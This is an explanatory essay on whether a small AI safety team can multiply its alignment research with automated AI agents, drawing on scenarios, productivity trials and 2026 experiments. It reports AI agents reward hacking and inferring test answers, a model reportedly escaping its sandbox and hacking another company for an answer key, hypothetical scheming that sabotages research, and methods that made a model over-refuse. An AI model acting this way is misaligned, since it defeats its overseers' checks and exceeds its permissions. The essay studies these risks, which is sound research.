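# Whether a small AI safety team can multiply its output with automated research assistants

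## The small team and the proposal to give it AI researchers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Much of this research happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, which have the models, training code and computers needed for experiments. But a company racing its rivals may have only ten to thirty staff who take misalignment seriously, among thousands working on other things. One proposal is for those few people to direct many AI agents to do alignment research for them. These agents are programs built on a language model that write code, run experiments and act on the results with little human help.

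### Ten people in a company that is racing

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes such a team. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on safety measures that are meant to work even if a model is misaligned. In the scenario, ten people inside an AI company worry a great deal about catastrophe from misaligned AI. The company's leaders claim to care about AI risk in general but give misalignment little weight. Like many start-ups, the company lets employees pursue their own ideas, so the ten have a fair amount of freedom as long as leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them. Their work must therefore cost the company little and stay out of everyone else's way, because colleagues will roll back any measure that slows them down. Within their own team, though, they can build things as complicated as they like.

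That allowance makes AI agents attractive here because the team can run research projects on its own share of the computers without relying on anyone else's patience. Shlegeris was thinking mostly of safety measures, and hoped that sympathetic researchers outside the company would multiply the efforts of the ten by producing work that the ten could import. Agents would also multiply the team's efforts, and the team already has them inside the company.

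People who know these companies disagree about how much ten staff could achieve. In the discussion under the essay, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that almost no useful measures avoid making someone's work harder. Shah thought ten very well-chosen people might manage something, but ten safety researchers picked at random probably would not. Another participant worried that the company might isolate its teams from one another, stop hiring people with safety concerns, or use AI automation to limit the real project to a small trusted group that excludes the safety staff.

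Shah's objection seems to me-too measures, such as monitoring, what it is to research only at a later stage.

Monitoring disrupts colleagues' work from the first day, while an experiment on a copy of a model disturbs nobody until someone wants to use the result. Suppose the team finds a better recipe for post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. The recipe does nothing for safety until the people who run post-training adopt it, and the ten will need political capital again to persuade them.

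Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, calls this situation Plan D. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders possible futures by political will, meaning how much the people in charge will give up to lower the risk, and by the lead time this provides for safety work. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leadership of the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. Under Plan D, the leadership does not give up its lead for this, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, and the main task left is to raise political will.

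Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the order of the plans deserves more confidence than the exact percentages. Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the outcome depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. The proposal resembles the work Greenblatt assigns to the Plan D team, which is to get as much safety research as possible out of the AI systems and prepare for a handoff, the point at which people let AI systems run alignment research and make its main decisions.

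Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors later reused the letters in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario, for choices facing a US president. Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that D there stands for "do nothing" or "default", meaning that the companies race as fast as they can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, called this the path the world was mostly still on. That judgement is about the industry's course and doesn't show how any one company treats its safety staff. Below, Plan D has Greenblatt's original meaning.

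### How small the teams are

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough count of full-time safety staff at four leading AI companies (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson 2026). The total was about 373 people, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI had around 200 of them, and xAI had two or three.

xAI had far fewer than ten safety staff, while OpenAI had many times thirty. OpenAI could still fit the scenario, because "safety" covers more than misalignment, including stopping users from getting help with weapons and protecting their mental health. The figure of 200 doesn't show how many people worked on misalignment or how many were free to act on what they found. Safety's share of OpenAI's staff may also be falling. A few days after Olson's column, Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*,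 reported a hiring plan that would roughly halve that share unless safety hiring kept pace.

Safety teams also lose people. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's largest alignment effort, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Several other safety-minded staff left that year. Commenters on Shlegeris's essay disagreed about why. One counted around six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, while another thought most had found the place unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. In February 2026 at least four senior figures, including the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). When one person leaves a team of ten, the team loses a tenth of its staff and perhaps the only person who understood some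 part of the work.

### What an automated researcher does

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and reports results with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each working in a sandbox, which is a closed-off workspace on a computer. The copies shared a forum for their findings and a store for their code, and a remote server scored their methods. Their problem was how to train a strong model with a much weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stood in for people who must one day supervise systems more capable than themselves.

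In a typical cycle, a copy started from a deliberately vague hint, such as a suggestion to give some training examples more weight than others. It proposed a method and tried it in a small experiment. If the method looked promising, the copy wrote the code for a fuller test, trained the strong model and sent the result to the server, which returned a score. The copy then analysed the result, posted its findings on the forum for the other eight copies, and began again. The researchers did not script these steps, and when they prescribed a fixed order of work, the copies made much less progress.

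People still had to choose the problem, build the scoring and inspect the results. The inspection mattered because some copies engaged in reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. On mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer every time. This raised the score but was useless for learning about weak teachers. On a coding task, another copy was supposed to find a way to predict whether a program was right, but instead ran the program against some tests and read off the answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Kokotajlo described a far more drastic case to 80,000 Hours, in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face,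 in search of an answer key.

Reward hacking can be blatant, and a careful reader of the code will often find it, but scheming is harder to detect. A scheming model strategically pursues a hidden objective, so it has a reason to behave well whenever it might be under test. As an automated researcher, it could do sound work for months and spoil only the experiments that would have exposed it. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt treats avoiding scheming as a large part of the difficulty in relying on AI systems at all.

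### Where the idea came from

In 2022, while working on alignment at OpenAI, Leike suggested that people might never solve the whole alignment problem themselves, but might not need to. They could pursue the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. The system would not need to outdo the best human experts, since it could work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. Leike thought a shortage of talent was the main limit on the field, which had more promising projects than people to pursue them. Automation would let an organisation make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power.

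The argument rests on the claim that judging an idea is often easier than having one. If a model can produce a hundred alignment proposals, or a million, a person only has to recognise the best. Leike repeated the point to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, as a reason to expect a lot of leverage from automation. One reply to the objection that people cannot judge such proposals was that good proposals from human researchers would then fail to win adoption too.

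That reply is correct but leaves out a difference in numbers. A team of ten with a thousand agents can't argue about each proposal at length, as a field that produces a few dozen serious ones a year can, and some of what the agents submit will be there because it looks good to the reviewer. Managers run the same risk on a smaller scale when they hire a person whose field they don't understand. Leike conceded a different weakness, that a system able to do alignment research could probably also speed up AI research in general, and might do that faster. He thought general AI research was heading for automation anyway.

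In July 2023 OpenAI made the idea a company project by forming the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, to solve alignment for superintelligent systems within four years. As AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarised the plan, the team would build a trustworthy, roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use it on the rest of the problem. The team had well-known leaders, the company's public backing and the promise of a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, but it lasted less than a year. Leike moved to Anthropic, where the nine copies of Claude later did their experiment.

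Plan D is the same idea without most of what the Superalignment team was supposed to have. The leadership is indifferent, and the computing budget is whatever the team can obtain. But the agents are far better. Leike wrote in 2022 that AI was nowhere near doing alignment research better than people. By 2026, agents could run the whole cycle of a research project on a suitable problem.

### The argument in five premises

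The case for giving a small team AI researchers can be set out as an argument:

1. AI agents can do useful alignment research.
2. The team can tell their good work from their bad work.
3. The team gets enough computing power, and access to good enough models.
4. The team can trust the work even though the workers resemble the systems under study.
5. All this happens in time to affect the systems that pose the danger.

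If all five premises hold, ten to thirty people can get much more alignment research done than a team that size normally could, and the research can lower the risk. Each premise can fail while the other four hold, so each needs testing against its own evidence. For example, agents might do excellent work that nobody has time to read, or the company might keep its best model for the engineers building the next one.

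The premises also affect one another. A team with more time can make do with fewer computers, up to a point. A team that can check everything hardly needs to trust its AI researchers, because it will catch a false result whether the cause was an honest mistake, reward hacking or scheming. For results it can't check, a team has to rely more on trusting the AI researchers, even though the alignment of such systems is in question.

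## What counts as multiplying a team's output

Whether AI agents could multiply a small team's output depends on what counts as output. One measure is agent-hours, the total time the agents spend working. Another is the number of experiments they finish. A stricter measure counts only findings that are correct and that somebody on the team understands well enough to defend. The team ultimately wants to lower the chance that a misaligned system does catastrophic harm.

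Agent-hours are by far the easiest of these to increase, since a team with the budget can start another hundred agents in an afternoon. As a made-up example, suppose a team of ten goes from one agent working around the clock to a hundred. Agent-hours rise from 168 a week to 16,800. Finished experiments rise less, from 3 a week to 200, because the agents repeat one another's work and queue for the same processors. The team used to read all three reports closely and trust two of the findings. Now it reads a dozen and trusts eight. It then has to get a finding into the company's next model. The post-training staff accepted one change from the safety team last quarter and will accept one this quarter, so the model the company releases is about as dangerous as it would have been without the extra agents.

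The agents in this example are perfectly competent, but the risk hardly changed even though agent-hours rose a hundredfold and trusted findings fourfold. Conversely, a single convincing demonstration that the company's newest model was scheming might do more for safety than the other 199 experiments that week. But nobody can observe a reduction in risk directly, and counting correct findings takes a long time, so most published evidence is about time saved and tasks finished.

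### The limit on partial automation

If a project used to take 100 hours of work and agents now do 80 hours of that work 20 times faster, their part takes 4 hours. People still spend 20 hours on the rest. The project now takes 24 hours, so the team is about 4.2 times faster.

More generally, let p be the share of the work that agents take over, measured by the time it used to need, and let s be how many times faster they do it. The overall speed-up is then

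S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. With p = 0.8 and s = 20, S is 1/(0.2 + 0.04), or about 4.2. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 5 here, so S cannot exceed 5 while people still do a fifth of the work.

| Share automated (p) | s = 5 | s = 20 | s = 100 | Limit for any s |
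|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

The tasks that people keep soon take up most of a project's time, as in the 24-hour project, where they take 20 hours. Doubling the agents' speed would save two hours and raise the speed-up from 4.2 to 4.5, whereas halving the time people spend on their tasks would save ten hours and raise it to 7.1. So once a team has good agents, it gains more from choosing questions or getting colleagues to adopt its results faster than from improving the agents further. For a hundredfold speed-up, agents would have to take over more than 99% of the work, including some of the judgement that people are least willing to hand over.

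The formula can overstate the gain because it leaves out any new work that automation creates. If people need another 20 hours to check what the agents did, the project takes 44 hours and the speed-up falls to 2.3. With 76 hours of checking, the team is no faster than it was without agents. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team also reported that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another's work, as they do in large software projects. A value of s measured with one agent on one task doesn't account for this coordination.

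Comparing how long projects take with and without agents can also understate the gain, because it leaves out projects that nobody would have attempted without agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment in which one researcher had 16 agents write a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the company's newest models with helping its engineers finish "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations.

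With automated research assistants, a safety team could repeat every experiment on six models when it would once have used one. The results would be more useful, but hardly six times as useful. People often had a reason for leaving a project undone, and much of the newly feasible work is probably worth less than the work already at the top of the list.

### What developers gained from AI tools

The best-known attempt to measure the speed-up is now mostly of historical interest. In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the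 abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and gathered data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). An 18% saving makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast, but both intervals include zero saving.

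METR considered these results unreliable and thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, particularly for $50 an hour, when the first trial had paid $150. The keenest AI users therefore tended to stay out of the trial. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

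These problems mostly push the measured speed-up down. Self-reports were too high, at least in the first trial. A developer who finishes a task with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it. Waiting for an agent is also less tiring than writing code, which may make an hour feel shorter than it was. Developers may also mean something other than speed when they say they are more productive. Some participants told METR that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, or that the finished code differed in quality or in the amount of documentation and testing. A developer who got more done in this sense could honestly report a large gain while the timed tasks showed a small one.

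Both trials used tools that are old by the standards of late 2026, so neither 19% slower nor 18% less time is a good estimate for a safety team today. The gap between how much people believe the tools help and the measured effect is more likely to have lasted, because better agents don't make it easier to guess how long the same work would have taken without them.

More recent evidence comes from system cards, in which AI companies describe a new model's abilities and risks, relying partly on what staff say. In a summary for the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. It based its judgement of the improvement mainly on a test of training a small language model quickly and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.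 Such answers can show what a model is useful for inside the company, but as estimates of time saved they are open to the same errors as the developers' guesses.

Anthropic also tracks the pace of development across the company. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reported that internal measures did not show AI producing a sustained doubling of that pace. Three weeks earlier, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had placed the model well below Anthropic's human researchers and engineers, and said its ability to speed up AI research inside the company was in line with current trends. Both cards came out before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information than METR's summary for the Mythos 5.2 card.

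A company's pace can rise much less than its employees' personal productivity. An engineer who writes code four times faster may still wait a week for processors to run it on, and then another week for a decision. In the formula, s is high for coding, but p is well below 1 because coding takes only part of a project's time.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The largest documented gains that small groups of people have made with agents are in mathematics, on projects where a computer could check the result. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. To formalise a proof, somebody must rewrite it in a language such as Lean, including the steps that mathematicians consider too obvious to mention, so that a program can check every step. Mathematicians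 expected formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London held a five-year grant to do it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed dozens of Claude agents that finished the formalization in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, according to Martin (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days, but the comparison is rough because professors also teach and don't work around the clock.

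The agents' first attempts had failed. They did well early on, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with collaborators. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab where Peng and one of those collaborators worked, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into smaller ones, and any other agent could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof had a separate file, so dozens of agents could work at once without editing the same code.

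According to Anthropic, Peng's only mathematical input was occasional high-level instructions, such as a request to finish one major theorem soon. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

In a later experiment, Anthropic also removed the researcher and the special platform. It gave 1,000 agents, one of them the leader, a shared database and ordinary programming tools, and they produced a proof in 28.7 hours. Martin reported that the proof was one-seventh as long as the original and took a third as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. These agents used a better model than the ones in August. They also started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the earlier agents had proved, so the second run doesn't show that 1,000 agents could have produced the proof without the first.

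Axiom Math, an AI company, took on a larger project, the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, with a proof that the list is complete. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom reported that its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version with 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, four of them core. The total is about the size of the largest safety team in the Plan D scenario, although the list doesn't show how much time each person gave.

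The fullest account of how Axiom divided the work is a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Axiom's initial plan had 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and agents claimed the tasks from a shared list. Some agents broke theorems into parts, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs or reviewed statements. An agent that needed an unproved theorem could pass it to another agent. The mathematicians dealt with the worst obstacles, and the engineers kept the system running.

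Early in the project, agents kept proving theorems slightly different from the ones Axiom needed. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusion followed from the assumption. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code that relied on such assumptions.

On 13 October, dozens of agents wrote code all day, but the project completed only one milestone. Counting agent-hours or lines of code would not have revealed the slowdown. The remaining problems contained many smaller ones, and the agents could not tell how much closer each new proof brought them to the goal. Axiom responded by splitting the work into smaller tasks and making the agents explain how the pieces would combine into the theorem it wanted.

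The agents also found mistakes in the published mathematics, including a false step in a 1986 argument by John Walter that the planned proof relied on. Axiom consulted two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and an older idea of Solomon's led to a different approach. The agents then worked out and formalised a new theorem to complete the proof.

Nobody had to read the 43.1 million lines to find out whether the reasoning was valid, because Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks each step against the rules of logic. The check is the same whether the author was a professor or an agent that had been cheating. This also makes it much easier to use large numbers of agents, since one agent can build on another's lemma without rereading the proof. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that mathematicians can break a problem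 into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together with confidence in every piece.

People still have to check that the theorem proved in Lean is the one they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows a, b and c to be zero. That statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement but will reject any attempt to prove it. The opposite mistake, a statement that is true but weaker than intended, is more dangerous because it can come with a valid proof. Of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counted around 38 in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

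For Fermat's Last Theorem this check was easy. Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, already contained a statement of the theorem, and a program confirmed that the agents had proved that statement, though Buzzard had to borrow a 96-core machine to compile the code. For Axiom's theorem, the definitions that give the statement its meaning run to about 5,600 lines, roughly one in every 7,700 lines of the project. A few specialists could read them, but as of mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thought the best evidence that Axiom had stated the theorem correctly was that its code proved it.

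Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that independent experts were satisfied with both projects. It contrasts them with a May 2026 paper from Meta, which claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks but turned out to be full of errors. Working in Lean evidently doesn't guarantee a sound result if nobody looks closely at what the code states.

The stricter measure of output counts only findings that are both correct and understood. The Fermat project produced a correct result but rather little understanding. Buzzard thought it taught us nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web. That hardly matters when the goal is to know that a proof is valid. An alignment team seldom has that goal, because its claims are usually about how a trained model behaves. If an agent reports that a new training recipe makes a model less deceptive, Lean can't check the claim, so the team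 has to work out whether the agent's test measured deception at all.

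## Alignment research that can be scored automatically

Some alignment research tasks are scorable, meaning that a program can grade the result with a number, such as a model's accuracy on questions with known answers. An agent working on such a task can try an approach, get a score and try another, hundreds of times if the budget allows, without waiting for anyone to read its reasoning. In two experiments from 2026, Claude agents worked on scorable alignment tasks. These experiments provide the most direct evidence for the first premise, that AI agents can do useful alignment research.

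### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Anthropic's nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the problem in 2023. The weaker model's labels are often wrong, and a strong model that learns to imitate them perfectly will copy the mistakes. A good method uses the labels to show the strong model what the task is, while letting it rely on what it already knows.

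Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and "result" is its accuracy with the method under test. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 1 means the strong model does as well as it would have with correct labels, and a PGR of 0 means it does no better than its teacher. As the research group EleutherAI notes, a strong model that copied its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would get 0.

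The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion. Both are tiny by 2026 standards, but the gap between them was wide, and a training run took less than two hours. Every task had two possible answers. On the chat data, the model had to pick which of two replies people preferred. On the mathematics and coding data, it had to judge whether a solution or program was correct.

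The agents developed their methods on the chat data. Half of the testing used questions from the same collections as the training data, and the rest used two other collections, so a method also had to work on unfamiliar material. Wen and colleagues kept mathematics and coding for later because agents had found ways to score well on them without using the teacher.

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods. One trained the student on all of the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. A third drew out the strong model's own judgement without any labels. The last trained the strong model to write critiques that would help the teacher. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours in total. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, the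 student would score 64.6% with the best published method and 79.4% with the agents' method.

The researchers were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones or combine old ones. The agents also put in far more hours, since two people working eight hours a day for a week would spend 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. So the agents beat a week of competent tuning, but a human team with the same freedom and hours might have done much better than 0.23.

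Some of the 0.97 may also come from fitting this particular test, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' sandboxes, but the agents could still learn from each score which methods suited the test questions, and agents even used the scores to work out a few of the answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between methods.

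### One of the methods the agents found

One method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as an unreliable witness and tries to work out when to believe it. It has five steps:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better. The method words the question in several ways and shows the replies in both orders. With three wordings this gives six answers. Their average shows which reply the strong model leans towards, and their spread shows how steady that preference is.
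2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different sorts of example. The method looks at the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average answer, the spread of its answers and whether the two models agree. It then finds the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave. It needs no correct labels for this.
3. Combine the two models' opinions with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
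4. Train the strong model on the resulting probabilities.
5. Use the trained model's answers to estimate the teacher's errors again, recompute the probabilities and train once more.

A made-up example shows how the third step works. Suppose the strong model puts the chance that reply A is better at 70%, but the teacher prefers B. The method estimates that, on examples like this one, the teacher picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The chance that A is better is then (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%. The teacher's label lowers the strong model's confidence in A but doesn't change its choice. If the teacher were more reliable on such examples, picking B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% of the time when A is better, the chance would fall to 21% and B would be chosen instead.

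Alternating between estimating hidden answers and improving the model is a standard statistical technique called expectation–maximisation. Most of the agents' other methods also used familiar ideas. One simple method, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then more gently on all of them. A much more elaborate method reached 0.93. It searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true answers from false ones, then adjusted the model to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places.

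Wen and colleagues expected many of the agents' directions to fail. They found most of the ideas intuitive once they saw them, though a few seemed alien. They also worried that the agents would raise the score by piling one trick on another, which would make the methods hard to reuse. The methods did get more complicated early in the experiment, but later the scores kept rising while the complexity stayed about the same.

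### Other datasets and a production model

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the agents' best methods from the chat data also worked on mathematics and coding. They let themselves adjust a method's settings but not add or remove parts. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it still scored twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. It depended heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

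These are good results for the best method, since 0.94 on a new subject is hard to explain as a quirk of the chat data. The failure on coding is harder to predict from a score, because both methods had looked excellent on the data the agents used. Somebody had to run them on the new data to learn that only one would carry over.

The researchers also tried the method with the unreliable witness on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of human preferences about helpful replies. Their best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, this method had a PGR of 0.78, so nobody had tried the 0.97 method at this scale.

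At the first step, the researchers made the model choose between two replies with a single letter, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that letting it reason before choosing would have helped, but they hadn't tried this. One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence that such methods can't work on large models, but the April experiment ended without a demonstrated improvement to any model that people use.

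### Ten failures in small models

Weak-to-strong supervision is practice for a future problem, but agents have also worked on faults in current models. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that starts from one example of unsafe behaviour, writes similar questions and fine-tunes the model on better answers. It cut a seven-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) from 68% to 42% on an outside benchmark, though people had chosen the type of training in advance.

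Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents much more freedom in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten kinds of failure in open models with two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the model. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could see one another's scores and build on one another's code.

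The rules barred agents from training on benchmark questions and from training a small model to imitate a larger model's answers. Imitation would have passed on the larger model's good behaviour without the agents discovering anything. In most of the methods, the small model learned from its own answers.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The agents' score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score they closed. If the original model scored 0.4 out of 1 and the trained one scored 0.7, the agents had closed half of the gap. This is the PGR formula with a perfect score as the ceiling. The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each failure. The researchers later tested whether the method still worked on a larger model, and the last column shows how many times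 larger that model was.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
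| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
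| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

The percentages are geometric means (for three numbers, the cube root of their product). If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. If the method makes no progress on the third benchmark, or makes the model worse, the score is zero. An agent therefore can't score well by perfecting one benchmark and neglecting the others.

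Chen and colleagues also ran teams with only one benchmark to aim at, and their methods did much worse on other benchmarks. One team closed 70.9% of the gap on one prompt injection test, but its winning method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second test and widened it by 11.9% on a third. Three more teams each did well on a different jailbreak benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the others.

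Some methods scored well on a jailbreak benchmark because they made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests, so a team that uses only that test could mistake a useless model for a success.

### What the capability check could miss

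To catch methods that damaged a model's general abilities, Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. They rejected a method if, on any of the three tests, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the original model.

This rule is lenient with so few questions. For a model that gets 70% of 200 questions right, the interval extends about 6 points on either side, so the two intervals overlap until the score falls by nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check can miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points, and say that it rules out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged.

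The concern is real, because the trained models got worse at following instructions for all ten failures. For five of them, including deception and jailbreaks, the fall was between 9.5 and 12 points. The check passed every one. General knowledge stayed level or improved in eight cases out of ten. A company would be unlikely to accept a 10-point fall in instruction-following in exchange for a safer model, and the staff in charge of post-training would probably notice it on the first day. A small team at a company racing its competitors can't bring them many methods like this.

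### Tests the agents had not seen

For each failure, the researchers held out one more benchmark that tested the same underlying fault in a different setting. For prompt injection, the agents had worked on ordinary text tasks, and the held-out benchmark gave the model control of software tools. For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. The gains remained when Chen and colleagues applied their chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

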